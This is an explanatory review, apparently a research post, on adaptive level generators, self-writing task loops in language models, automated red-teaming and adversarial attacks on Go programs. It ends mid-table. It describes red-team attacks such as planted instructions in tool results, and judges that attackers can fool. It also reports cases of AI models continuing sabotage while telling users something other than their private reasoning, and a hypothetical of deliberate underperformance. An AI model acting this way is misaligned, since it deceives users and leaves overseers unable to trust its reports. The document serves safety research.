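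*AI Finds A Way* distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with glitches that let an agent bypass the task. Designers can usually fix a flawed reward by changing what the agent is rewarded for, and a glitch by changing the environment. Both fixes are harder when a generator builds the levels, because it can create situations that nobody considered when writing the reward.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a reason to distrust a reward function in environments it wasn't written for. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross familiar kinds of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it. According to the paper, a reward function is evidence of what the designer wants only in the environments it was written for. Any other reward function that would lead to similar behaviour there should count as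 equally likely. Some of these penalise lava and others don't, so the robot has reason to be careful.

A generator could use this uncertainty to decide where to ask for help. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps a probability for each candidate reward function and looks for the environment in which its current estimate is likely to do worst, because a demonstration there is particularly informative. Suppose "cheese" and "corner" are equally likely goals for the mouse, and it has time to reach only one. Any choice on a distinguishing level has an expected regret of 0.5, so the generator should ask for help there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, treating the goal as uncertain on rare levels.

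Minimax regret can also cover uncertain rewards directly. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), the possible environments may differ in their rewards as well as in how they respond to actions. This protects against a wrong reward only if the possibilities the designer included contain the right reward or one close to it.

### When the deployment distribution is unknown

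Even with a correct reward, minimax regret ignores how common each situation is. Suppose a driver can't tell whether a road is icy. Driving slowly loses 10 points on a dry road compared with driving fast, and driving fast loses 20 points on an icy road compared with driving slowly. The minimax regret policy is to drive fast a third of the time. These are the average losses per trip:

| Share of icy roads | Always fast | Always slow | Minimax regret policy |
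|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 0 | 6.7 |

The minimax regret policy loses 6.7 points whatever the weather. If nobody knows how common ice will be, this is a strong argument for it, because no other policy has a smaller worst loss. The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues support minimax regret for the same reason when the risk is a wrongly learned goal. But if the designer knows that ice is very rare, it makes little sense to lose 6.7 points on every trip to avoid losing 20 on one trip in 10,000.

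Often the designer knows something in between, for example that at most 5% of roads will be icy. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise the worst regret over a limited family of possible test distributions. Their method is for machine learning in general, but the idea also applies to level generators. For any share of ice up to 5%, always driving fast is the best policy, so its regret is 0 across the family. Regret here compares a policy with the best policy for each distribution, not with a driver who knows where the ice is. This comparison also removes the irreducible regret from the T-mazes if the goal is on each side equally often in every distribution.

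Agarwal and Zhang show that minimising the worst error over a family of distributions doesn't guarantee low regret. For instance, if the best possible error is 40% on one distribution and 0% on another, a model with 40% error on both has the smallest possible worst error, even though another model has no error on the second.

### When the designer has a sample

In practice, a designer is more likely to have a collection of realistic levels than an exact distribution. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran et al., 2024) tested how generators perform in this situation. In its mazes, moss was more common near the goal and lava was more common far from it. The student saw only its immediate surroundings, so the best strategy was to explore mossy areas first. The level space also contained mazes where these clues were meaningless or reversed, and no single strategy is best for both kinds of maze.

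DRED trains a generative model on the designer's sample of 512 realistic mazes. The model turns each maze into a short code and can turn codes back into mazes. DRED produces a new maze by blending the codes of two mazes from the sample. New mazes enter the buffer only if the student has solved them at least once, and they make up a small share of training at first.

On 2,048 unseen realistic mazes, DRED's average return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. On mazes nine times as large, it solved three times as many as the next best method. Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly because their training mazes drifted away from the realistic ones. Starting ACCEL with the 512 sample mazes didn't prevent this, since its edits soon destroyed the clues. Limiting the share of edited mazes early in training worked much better, but not as well as the generative model.

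This is good evidence against ignoring a known distribution, but not a clean test of exact regret. Part of the drift comes from the source of the levels, because random mazes and random edits don't preserve the clues, whatever score the generator uses. Garcin and colleagues also found drift caused by selection alone. In Miner, a Procgen game, prioritising levels by prediction error kept test scores from improving even when the student had more training levels. As a simple check, they suggest comparing the student's average return on the generator's mix with its average return when all the original levels count equally. A large gap suggests that the mix has moved too far.

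Relying on a sample can bring back the problem of rare levels. If one realistic maze in 10,000 needs a key, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 512 contains none, and a model trained on that sample is unlikely to generate such a maze. DRED solved twice as many unusual mazes as the next best method, including kinds that were almost certain not to be in the sample. But those mazes followed the same rule about moss and lava, so they test new arrangements of familiar features rather than a skill the sample never required.

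## How the student's behaviour distorts the search

Most generators score a level by how the student plays it, so the student's behaviour helps decide what it will practise next. If that behaviour hides a weakness, the generator may stop supplying the levels that would correct it. The word "exploitation" can refer to three different problems here:

- The score is wrong because the student explored badly, as when a mouse that has never found the cheese makes a solvable maze look unsolvable. The evidence for this problem is strong, because better scores alone greatly improved the students in Keys and Chests and in the key mazes.
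- The generator and the students settle into a pattern in which scores are low although the student is still unskilled. Training then has nothing to push it towards the missing skill. Experiments with PAIRED and with language models contain likely cases, but it is hard to isolate the cause in a system where several networks learn at once.
- A model that understands its training deliberately performs worse than it could in order to influence that training, and the main experiments with PAIRED, PLR and task-writing language models provide no evidence of this.

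### The feedback loop in PLR

Suppose the mouse solves a certain kind of maze only 1% of the time and has learned to expect failure there. Robust PLR then treats a new maze of this kind as follows:

1. The mouse plays the maze and almost certainly fails. Positive value loss (PVL) is about 0, because the result was no better than the prediction. MaxMC is 0 or slightly negative, because the mouse has never earned anything in this maze.
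2. The maze doesn't enter a full buffer, since a new maze must score higher than the one it would replace.
3. The mouse learns only from mazes in the buffer, so it gets no practice on this one.
4. When a similar maze turns up, the mouse fails again and the maze gets another low score.

More attempts would help, but many are needed. At a success rate of 1%, 20 attempts all fail about 82% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts.

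A maze can also drop out after a lucky success has put it in the buffer. With PVL, one failed replay takes its score back to about 0. The staleness part of the replay formula doesn't make up for this, because the mouse has only just played the maze. The maze then has one of the lowest replay probabilities in the buffer, and PLR removes the lowest first, so the loop can start again. With MaxMC, the loop corrects itself after the first success, because the best past return stays near 1 and each further failure lowers the prediction, which raises the score. If the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the score rises from about 0.5 to 0.9.

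The loop does more harm when the difficult kind of maze is rare. A run includes half a million random mazes. If one in 100 is of the difficult kind, the mouse meets about 5,000 of them and, at a 1% success rate, solves about 50, which is enough for some to enter the buffer. If only one in 10,000 is, the mouse meets about 50 and has a 61% chance of solving none. Practice on other mazes can still break the loop. If it raises the success rate on the difficult kind from 1% to 10%, the chance of solving none of the 50 falls to about 0.5%.

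PLR's formulas therefore imply that the loop is most dangerous when the levels are rare and need a skill that other levels don't teach. Jiang and colleagues' 2021 experiments did not track what happened to levels that the student never solved, so there is no direct measurement of how often the loop occurs.

### Does training reward a low score?

In PLR, no training signal rewards the student's policy for lowering a level's score. Failing a hard level may lead to easier levels later, and so to higher future returns, but the update rule credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Robust PLR also doesn't update the policy on episodes in new levels, which give most levels their first score.

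The value function learns by reducing the gap between its predictions and the actual outcomes, and PVL measures part of that gap. Training it therefore tends to lower PVL, whether the student has learned to succeed or only to expect failure. This can happen without any bad behaviour from the student, because accurate predictions are enough to lower PVL.

In PAIRED, failure has the opposite effect on the score, because a protagonist that does worse increases its gap to the antagonist. Jiang and colleagues have both students maximise their own return, while *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* describes the protagonist as minimising the gap. These objectives are equivalent for the protagonist on any given level, because it cannot change the antagonist's return there and can shrink the gap only by playing better.

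The score can also fall without any gain in skill if the antagonist fails too, although the antagonist's training doesn't favour this because it loses reward when it fails. *AI Finds A Way* describes PAIRED's agents as having learned to collude. Since neither student earns anything by failing, many such cases may have a simpler explanation. Two students that learn from the same levels with the same algorithm are likely to fail in the same places.

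### PAIRED in the racing game

PAIRED's learning dynamics fail most clearly in the racing game from the 2021 experiments. A car earns 1,000 points for covering a whole track and loses 0.1 points per time step. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 5 million steps and tested them on the 20 copies of Formula One tracks.

PAIRED's protagonists averaged 19 points, compared with 341 for domain randomization. Their average was negative on nine of the 20 tracks, meaning they lost more points to the time penalty than they earned by driving. By the end of training, they could no longer drive even the simpler tracks of the original game.

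PAIRED's generator could learn to produce simple tracks that suited the antagonist because it is scored on the gap between the antagonist's points and the protagonist's. Suppose the antagonist earns 900 points on a round track and 600 on a twisting one, while the protagonist earns 100 and 50. The gap is 800 on the round track and 550 on the twisting one, so training pushes the generator towards round tracks.

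In theory, building the easiest tracks that the protagonist can't yet drive should help it improve. This assumes that the protagonist learns from those tracks, and it didn't. The gap between it and the antagonist stayed large, so the score still reflected its weakness, and the generator kept building tracks that exposed it. The antagonist could drive these tracks, so the failure was avoidable, but it wasn't a blind spot because they were plentiful in training. The blind spots were on harder tracks, which the generator had stopped building.

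REPAIRED, the hybrid with replay buffers, reduced the problem. PAIRED's generator still builds new tracks, and its reward is still the gap, but each student learns only from tracks it replays from its own buffer. This probably helps because hard tracks from earlier in training can stay in the buffer after the generator has started building simpler ones.

REPAIRED averaged 293 points, far more than PAIRED but less than domain randomization. Domain randomization did better than REPAIRED on 19 of the 20 tracks, although their overall means differ by less than two standard errors. Robust PLR, which uses the same kind of buffer with random tracks, averaged 534. Replay can therefore recover much of the performance lost to a bad generator, but in this game it worked better with random tracks than with a trained generator.

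### Entropy bonuses and imitation

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* traces PAIRED's poor results to two problems. The first is entropy collapse, in which the generator's choices became much less random early in training, so it built a narrow range of levels. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the layouts became sparser during training. The second is that the protagonist can fall so far behind that it stops learning from the levels it gets, as happened in the racing game.

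The paper tests a remedy for each. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and both students for keeping their choices varied. Behavioural cloning has the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which can already drive the tracks. It adds a term to the protagonist's loss:

Loss = ordinary loss + c × D_KL(π_antagonist ‖ π_protagonist)

D_KL measures how much the two students' action probabilities differ in the situations the protagonist encounters, and c sets the strength of the imitation. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

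The table shows mean returns on the Formula One tracks over ten runs, and mean success rates on 12 test mazes over five runs.

| Version of PAIRED | Racing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| One-way cloning and entropy bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
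| Two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Replay method for comparison | 531 (robust PLR) | 64% (robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The racing figure for the original PAIRED is 26 here and 19 in the 2021 paper, but both papers list the same per-track results, which average 26.

The entropy bonus is the only single change that helped in all three settings. In racing, it accounts for most of the improvement, and the tracks became more complex again. Part of the gain may come from tuning, which tried many combinations of hyperparameters and used three of the 20 test tracks. But the rise from 26 to 498 is probably too large for tuning to explain fully.

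Cloning is less reliable. Two-way cloning with an entropy bonus produced the best racing results, ahead of robust PLR, but without the bonus it made PAIRED worse in both kinds of maze. The paper suggests that the antagonist didn't need to copy the protagonist in the 25-block mazes because the two already earned similar returns in training.

That similarity is also evidence that low scores can hide poor skill. The gap between the students was small, but the original PAIRED's protagonists solved only 24% of the test trials. Robust PLR's students solved 64% with the same block budget, so much of the failure was avoidable, and the gap gave the generator little information about it.

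Two-way cloning may make this worse. It rewards the students for acting alike, including when both are wrong, so it can lower the score without improving the protagonist. In racing, where the antagonist was far ahead, the protagonist had much to gain from imitation. In mazes where both students had the same weaknesses, imitation could remove the few differences that would have revealed those weaknesses. This explanation fits the results, but the paper includes no test of it.

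Another experiment replaced PAIRED's trained generator with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gap between two students as the score. In mazes, this version did worse than PAIRED with an entropy bonus. On three validation mazes, it also did much worse than ordinary ACCEL, which makes the same kind of edits but scores levels by PVL. The gap between two imperfect students can therefore be a worse guide than PVL, despite PVL's own biases, so PAIRED's difficulties don't come only from the trained generator.

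### Language models that write their own tasks

The same loop appears when language models write the tasks they train on. One model, or one role of a model, writes problems and another solves them. The writer needs a reward that favours problems that are neither trivial nor impossible, and this reward usually depends on the solver's performance.

*COvolve* takes the simplest approach. It minimises the solver's success rate and relies on hand-written checks to exclude impossible environments, though it suggests regret as a future alternative. Absolute Zero and R-Zero instead give the writer no reward for problems that are clearly too easy or too hard.

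#### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to write and solve small programming problems, with no human-written examples except one trivial program. In each problem, the solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and determines the correct answer.

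The solver attempts each problem several times. If its average success rate is 0 or 1, the writer's reward is 0, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. This is regret with the never-solved problems removed. On paper, the reward is highest for problems that the solver almost never gets right. But with n attempts, such problems often show no success at all, and the writer's average reward for a problem with true success rate p is

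(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten attempts, this gives:

| True success rate | Writer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The writer's average reward peaks when the solver succeeds about 23% of the time. A problem the solver gets right 1% of the time gives the writer slightly less reward than one it gets right 90% of the time. The solver's lack of success in its weakest areas therefore steers the writer away from them, much as it steers PLR.

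Unlike in PLR, every valid problem enters the store, whatever its reward, and the solver also trains on valid problems it has never solved. A reward of 0 makes the writer less likely to produce similar problems, but it doesn't remove the problem from training.

The writer and solver share one network, and the writer earns more when the solver fails more often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. But Zhao and colleagues reward the solver only for correct answers, and they compare rewards separately for each role and problem type, so the solver earns nothing for making a problem look harder by answering it wrongly.

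The main safeguards are checks on the problems themselves. The program must run without errors, must not use certain risky packages, and must give the same output twice in a row. The last check is meant to exclude randomness, but a program that returns the result of a coin toss would still pass half the time. No solver can predict its output more than half the time, so if such a program got through, it could keep earning the writer a reward of about 0.5 even though the solver had nothing left to learn from it.

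Zhao and colleagues did not test removing these checks, but they tested two parts of the writer's design on a model with 7 billion parameters. The writer normally sees some earlier problems and has to produce something different. With a fixed prompt instead, the model's average fell from 38.4% to 33.1% on mathematics tests and from 55.2% to 54.4% on coding tests, which suggests that variety matters. When only the solver's role was trained, the overall average fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8% to 45.4%. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from practice on valid and varied problems, rather than from the writer learning to target weaknesses.

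In a run with a Llama model, some of the written reasoning was worrying, including a passage about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues call for more safety research but don't show that such passages affected the problems or the answers. The interpreter wouldn't catch this kind of reasoning, since it checks only code and results.

#### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check. Two copies of a language model start out the same, and one becomes a challenger that writes mathematics questions while the other becomes the solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the challenger's reward is

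1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions similar to others in the same batch, with a minimum of 0. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward for giving the most common one.

The formula resembles learnability, but it measures agreement instead of success. The two can come apart, as these four cases show (ignoring the penalty):

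| Solver's ten answers | True success rate | Challenger's reward | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same and right | 100% | 0 | No |
| All the same and wrong | 0% | 0 | No |
| Five the same and right, the rest scattered | 50% | 1 | Yes |
| Five the same and wrong, the rest scattered and wrong | 0% | 1 | Yes, with the wrong answer |

A solver that is confidently wrong looks exactly like one that has mastered the question. Its confidence removes the question from training, so the solver's own behaviour creates this blind spot. Training that reinforces a mistake is harmful. An ambiguous question can also keep a high reward if the solver alternates between two readings of it.

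*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train models that answer questions about images, makes a related criticism. The reward reflects how confused the solver is, but not whether answering the question would teach it to use tools, which is the skill the paper's method is meant to train.

R-Zero still worked well at first. Over three rounds, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1, but it fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked at 27.4 after the first round and then fell to about 25. Both stayed well above their starting points. Huang and colleagues found that larger models started to decline later.

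Wrong labels are probably part of the cause. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) cites the R-Zero paper as reporting that the accuracy of the solver's majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Harder questions would lower this figure even if the solver had not got worse. But the solver trains on these answers either way, so by the third round more than a third of its labels were wrong.

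Huang and colleagues tested two safeguards by removing them from the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.8 | 28.7 |
| Without the filter on agreement | 47.4 | 26.7 |

Both safeguards helped. The repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it can miss a problem that is reworded or repeated in a later batch. The filter removes many ambiguous questions, because the solver's answers to them tend to be scattered, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the solver gives half the time.

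Training the challenger also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by 4.9 points compared with using an untrained challenger, and raised the averages of three other models by 1.5 to 1.8 points. An adaptive task writer can therefore improve training even when its reward is flawed, although these tests don't show whether it finds the solver's worst weaknesses.

#### Adding a second opinion

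Comparing the solver with other models can expose confident mistakes. Selvendran and Zhang used three solvers. Two were the same trained model with different amounts of randomness in its answers, and the third was a smaller Llama model. They added a reward for questions on which the solvers' most common answers differed. If the main solver is confidently wrong and the Llama model disagrees, the question earns a reward, whereas R-Zero would have given none.

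This is similar to adding an antagonist and has similar weaknesses. Solvers that share a mistake still agree. A question can also earn a reward because the Llama model gets it wrong, even if the main solver always answers correctly. If the two versions of the main solver are confidently wrong, a majority vote still produces the wrong label. Disagreement can reveal that something is unclear, but deciding which answer is right requires another source of information.

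The solver trained with this reward scored 1.3 points higher than the R-Zero solver on competition mathematics and 0.6 points lower on an easier test. This is weak evidence for the new reward, because the new solver had an extra round of training that the R-Zero solver did not get. Selvendran and Zhang ran their reward for only one round, so they did not test whether it prevents the decline over several rounds.

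## What automated red-teaming shows

Developers of language models run a similar kind of search when they test a model for harmful behaviour. In automated red-teaming, a program looks for inputs that make a target model misbehave, for instance by helping with a crime or by obeying instructions hidden in a web page. The parts correspond roughly like this:

| Environment design | Automated red-teaming |
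|---|---|
| Level | A prompt, or a whole scenario with files and tools |
| Generator | The attacker, usually a language model |
| Regret estimate | A judge's score for how harmful the reply is |
| Student | The target model |

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies much the same search to game situations and to prompts. A method called MADRID looks for weaknesses in an agent that plays simulated football. It sorts game situations into a grid by the position of the ball, makes small changes to stored situations and keeps those with higher regret. Rainbow Teaming sorts prompts by features such as the type of harm and the style of attack, and uses a judge model to decide whether a changed prompt should replace the stored one. Meta used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

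### Where the comparison breaks down

MADRID measures regret against a reference policy, which shows how well an agent could have done in the same situation. Harm scores usually have no such baseline. They don't need one if only harm matters, because the target can nearly always refuse. When it can, the lowest achievable harm is 0 and the harm score equals regret, but a target that refuses everything then gets a perfect score.

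When replies are also judged on usefulness, the best one may depend on facts that the prompt doesn't contain. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine could come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. Any reply the target gives will be wrong for one of them, as in the two mazes with the fork. A harm score counts only the mistake of helping the poisoner, so training against it pushes the target towards refusing both.

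Prompts also have no clear counterpart to a maze with the cheese behind solid walls. The closest is probably an attack that no defender could be expected to resist, such as one that rewrites the user's own instructions. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) rule out such attacks when they train the OpenAI attacker model for which the paper is named. The attacker may change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unprivileged files. Automatic checks reject anything else, and a rejected attack earns no reward. These checks do roughly the job that a shortest-path program does for mazes.

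### Attackers that settle on a few attacks

Trained attackers, like trained level generators, tend to repeat whatever scored well. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and the model converged on a few prompts. Later methods added a curiosity reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first generated varied goals, then trained an attacker to reach them in different ways. Rainbow Teaming gets its variety from the grid, but only along the features its designers chose.

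Automated attackers still lose variety as they train. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss in an attacker with 14 billion parameters that trains alongside a smaller defender. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request and earns a reward of 1 for each one that works, with no bonus for variety. The update then compares each attack with the average for its group. If four of the 16 work, each success counts about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, the group has no effect on the update, so the attacker learns nothing about the hardest requests.

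To measure variety, Tava converted attacks into vectors that represent their meaning and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. Dividing this by the figure for the untrained attacker gives the share of diversity that remains:

| Run | After 8 updates | After 16 updates | After 24 updates | Final gain in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 81 points |
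| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 58 points |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 77 points |

The last column gives the percentage-point increase in how often the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original defender. The attacker became far more effective while its attacks lost more than a third of their variety. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. An early check on variety could also mislead, because in two of the runs variety first rose well above its starting level. The measurements cover only 26 requests, and Tava chose the stopping point after seeing most of the results, but all three runs ended with nearly the same results.

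Training the defender alongside the attacker might push the attacker to keep finding new attacks, since old ones should stop working, but the evidence is mixed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared an attacker trained alone with one trained by self-play, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker trained alone converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from very different requests. The self-play attacker continued to produce varied attacks.

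By contrast, in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), training the defender alongside the attacker made little difference to attack diversity. By the end of training, 83–88% of attacks shared a common opening when the defender trained too, and 80–92% did when it stayed fixed. One possible reason is that the defender hardly changed, since each of its updates took only about 12 optimisation steps. The self-play experiment also used different models and a different training method, so the two results don't directly conflict.

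For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues train the attacker against many defenders at once and on a wide range of tasks, so an attack that relies on one defender's quirks gets little reward from the others. The attacker can also try an attack, read the defender's response and revise the attack before submitting it. In a separate test, an untrained attacker found more successful attacks by revising than by making the same number of independent attempts. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

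GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than human red-teamers did on scenarios from a 2025 competition. These scenarios differed from those in its training, so the result is good evidence that a trained attacker can generalise. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because the comparison doesn't include weaknesses that both GPT-Red and the humans missed.

### When the judge is wrong

An attacker can only learn to find what its judge scores as harmful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. Its instructions can be adapted to any goal that can be put into words, which avoids building a separate scoring program for each kind of harm. The resulting attacker also succeeded on goals outside its training, but any errors in the judge's scores become part of the attacker's reward.

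False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 110 replies, of which only 10 are harmful. An attacker rewarded for flagged replies would mostly learn to elicit harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. Training the target on the same scores would teach it to avoid harmless replies that look bad.

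Missed harms create blind spots more directly, because the attacker is not rewarded for finding them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence of dangerous instructions, which they note misses the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, they checked whether a reply contained a certain keyword. That catches more wordings, but it could also count a refusal as harmful if it names the substance in a warning.

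A judge may also lack the information it needs. In tests for sabotage, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined cases where a model continued sabotage that its earlier reasoning had discussed, and compared the model's private reasoning with what it told the user. The two disagreed in 65% of these cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. A judge that read only what the model told the user could easily have judged such work harmless.

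Attackers can also exploit the scoring rules. Wallace and colleagues warn that an attacker has many ways to cheat by editing parts of the defender's task that no real adversary could reach. Their checks, some written in ordinary code and some run by language models, are meant to keep the attacker from gaining anything by cheating. They report that the checks work very well, based on a qualitative assessment rather than an error rate. The language models that run some of the checks could also share weaknesses with the models they supervise.

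*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) has the judge compare replies instead of scoring each one. Comparisons are probably easier to make consistently, since the judge doesn't have to keep the same scale across thousands of prompts. But they don't help if the same misleading feature sways the judge in every comparison.

### Training attackers and defenders together

*ACEA* (2026) lists five recent methods that train an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) shows how such training typically works. The two models take turns learning, and each stays fixed during the other's turn. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is 1 minus the harm score. On harmless requests, which come from a separate collection, its reward depends on how helpful it is. Without the harmless requests, the defender could earn full reward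 by refusing everything.

This supplies part of the missing baseline, but it also means the game is no longer zero-sum. As *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* points out, the goals of a defender that also has to be helpful aren't simply the opposite of the attacker's. The minimax regret guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even in equilibrium.

The same paper argues against using one network for both roles, because what it learns in one role can affect its behavior in the other. For example, the attacker might learn to refuse to write attacks, and the defender would then look safe only because it wasn't being attacked. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* produced varied attacks with a single shared network, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

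A defender can learn its training examples perfectly and still be easy to attack. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the defender trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the last five rounds, it had moved towards the preferred reply on every training pair checked, yet 57–65% of the attacker's new attempts worked. More training per round might have helped, but accuracy on past attacks was a poor guide to how well the defender would resist new ones.

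*CoDeL* (2026) reports better results for agents that must ignore instructions planted in their data. Its defender trained in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and similar jobs, and was then tested on two collections of attacks that adapt to the defence in use. In one collection, 8.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9% for the best alternative and about 42% for another common defence. In the other, 12.4% succeeded. The defender had not trained on these attacks, so it had learned more than a list of known tricks. But both collections build on AgentDojo, so the defender faced the new attacks in familiar surroundings.

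OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training each main model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red reliably breaks the company's models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.6, which was trained against GPT-Red, as the company's most robust model so far against planted instructions, but they write that robustness is far from solved. A harder test of any defender is to freeze it and train a new attacker to beat it, and researchers have done this most thoroughly in the board game Go.

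### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its strength depends on the number of positions it examines per move, called visits. With 64 visits it already plays better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary isn't good at Go in general, but it wins by leading KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect that the group is in danger. This cyclic attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

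Self-play had left a blind spot. KataGo's training opponent was a copy of itself, which had the same weakness and no reason to exploit it. Go should also be an easy place to fix such a weakness, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and human players quickly learn to see the danger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

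- KataGo's developer started a small share of training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained the cyclic pattern.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the design of the network caused the problem.

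The first two defences stopped the attacks they had trained against. The original adversary never beat the KataGo version trained on cyclic positions, and in the nine-round experiment each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the previous attacker. New attackers still got through:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
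| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute behind the study. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The transformer version also lost to cyclic attacks, so the type of network isn't the cause.

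Attacking also took much less computing power than defending. The gift attacker used 6% as much as KataGo's own training. The last attacker in the nine-round series used 26% as much as that experiment's defender used in total, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much as the same defender.

These results suggest that training may not fix a failure even after the adversary finds it. The defenders trained on many cyclic positions and learned to handle them, but the weakness returned when the ring had a different size or different stones inside it. These variants are nearly the same to a human player. More examples of one variant won't remove a blind spot if the program learns to recognise only that variant.

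The nine rounds also show that a weak attacker can make a defender look strong. Three of the defenders did well against the attacker trained to beat them, but the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck. PAIRED has the same problem when its antagonist fails alongside the protagonist.

It is less clear how many separate weaknesses KataGo has. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the separately trained attack and the one against the transformer are both still cyclic. That may mean only a few weaknesses remain. But many of the new attackers started from an earlier cyclic attacker, which makes another cyclic attack the easiest for them to find. The attacker that found the gift attack started from a much earlier stage of training, which was meant to encourage exploration.

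### Forecasting failures too rare to find

A search can miss a failure that later appears among millions of users. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from a small sample of prompts. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it causes a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that never caused a failure in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, which matters once users send millions of such prompts.

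Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let p(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for large n

−log p(n) ≈ K · n^(−c)

where K and c are constants that the method fits to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues the pattern:

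| Prompts | Exponent | Highest expected probability |
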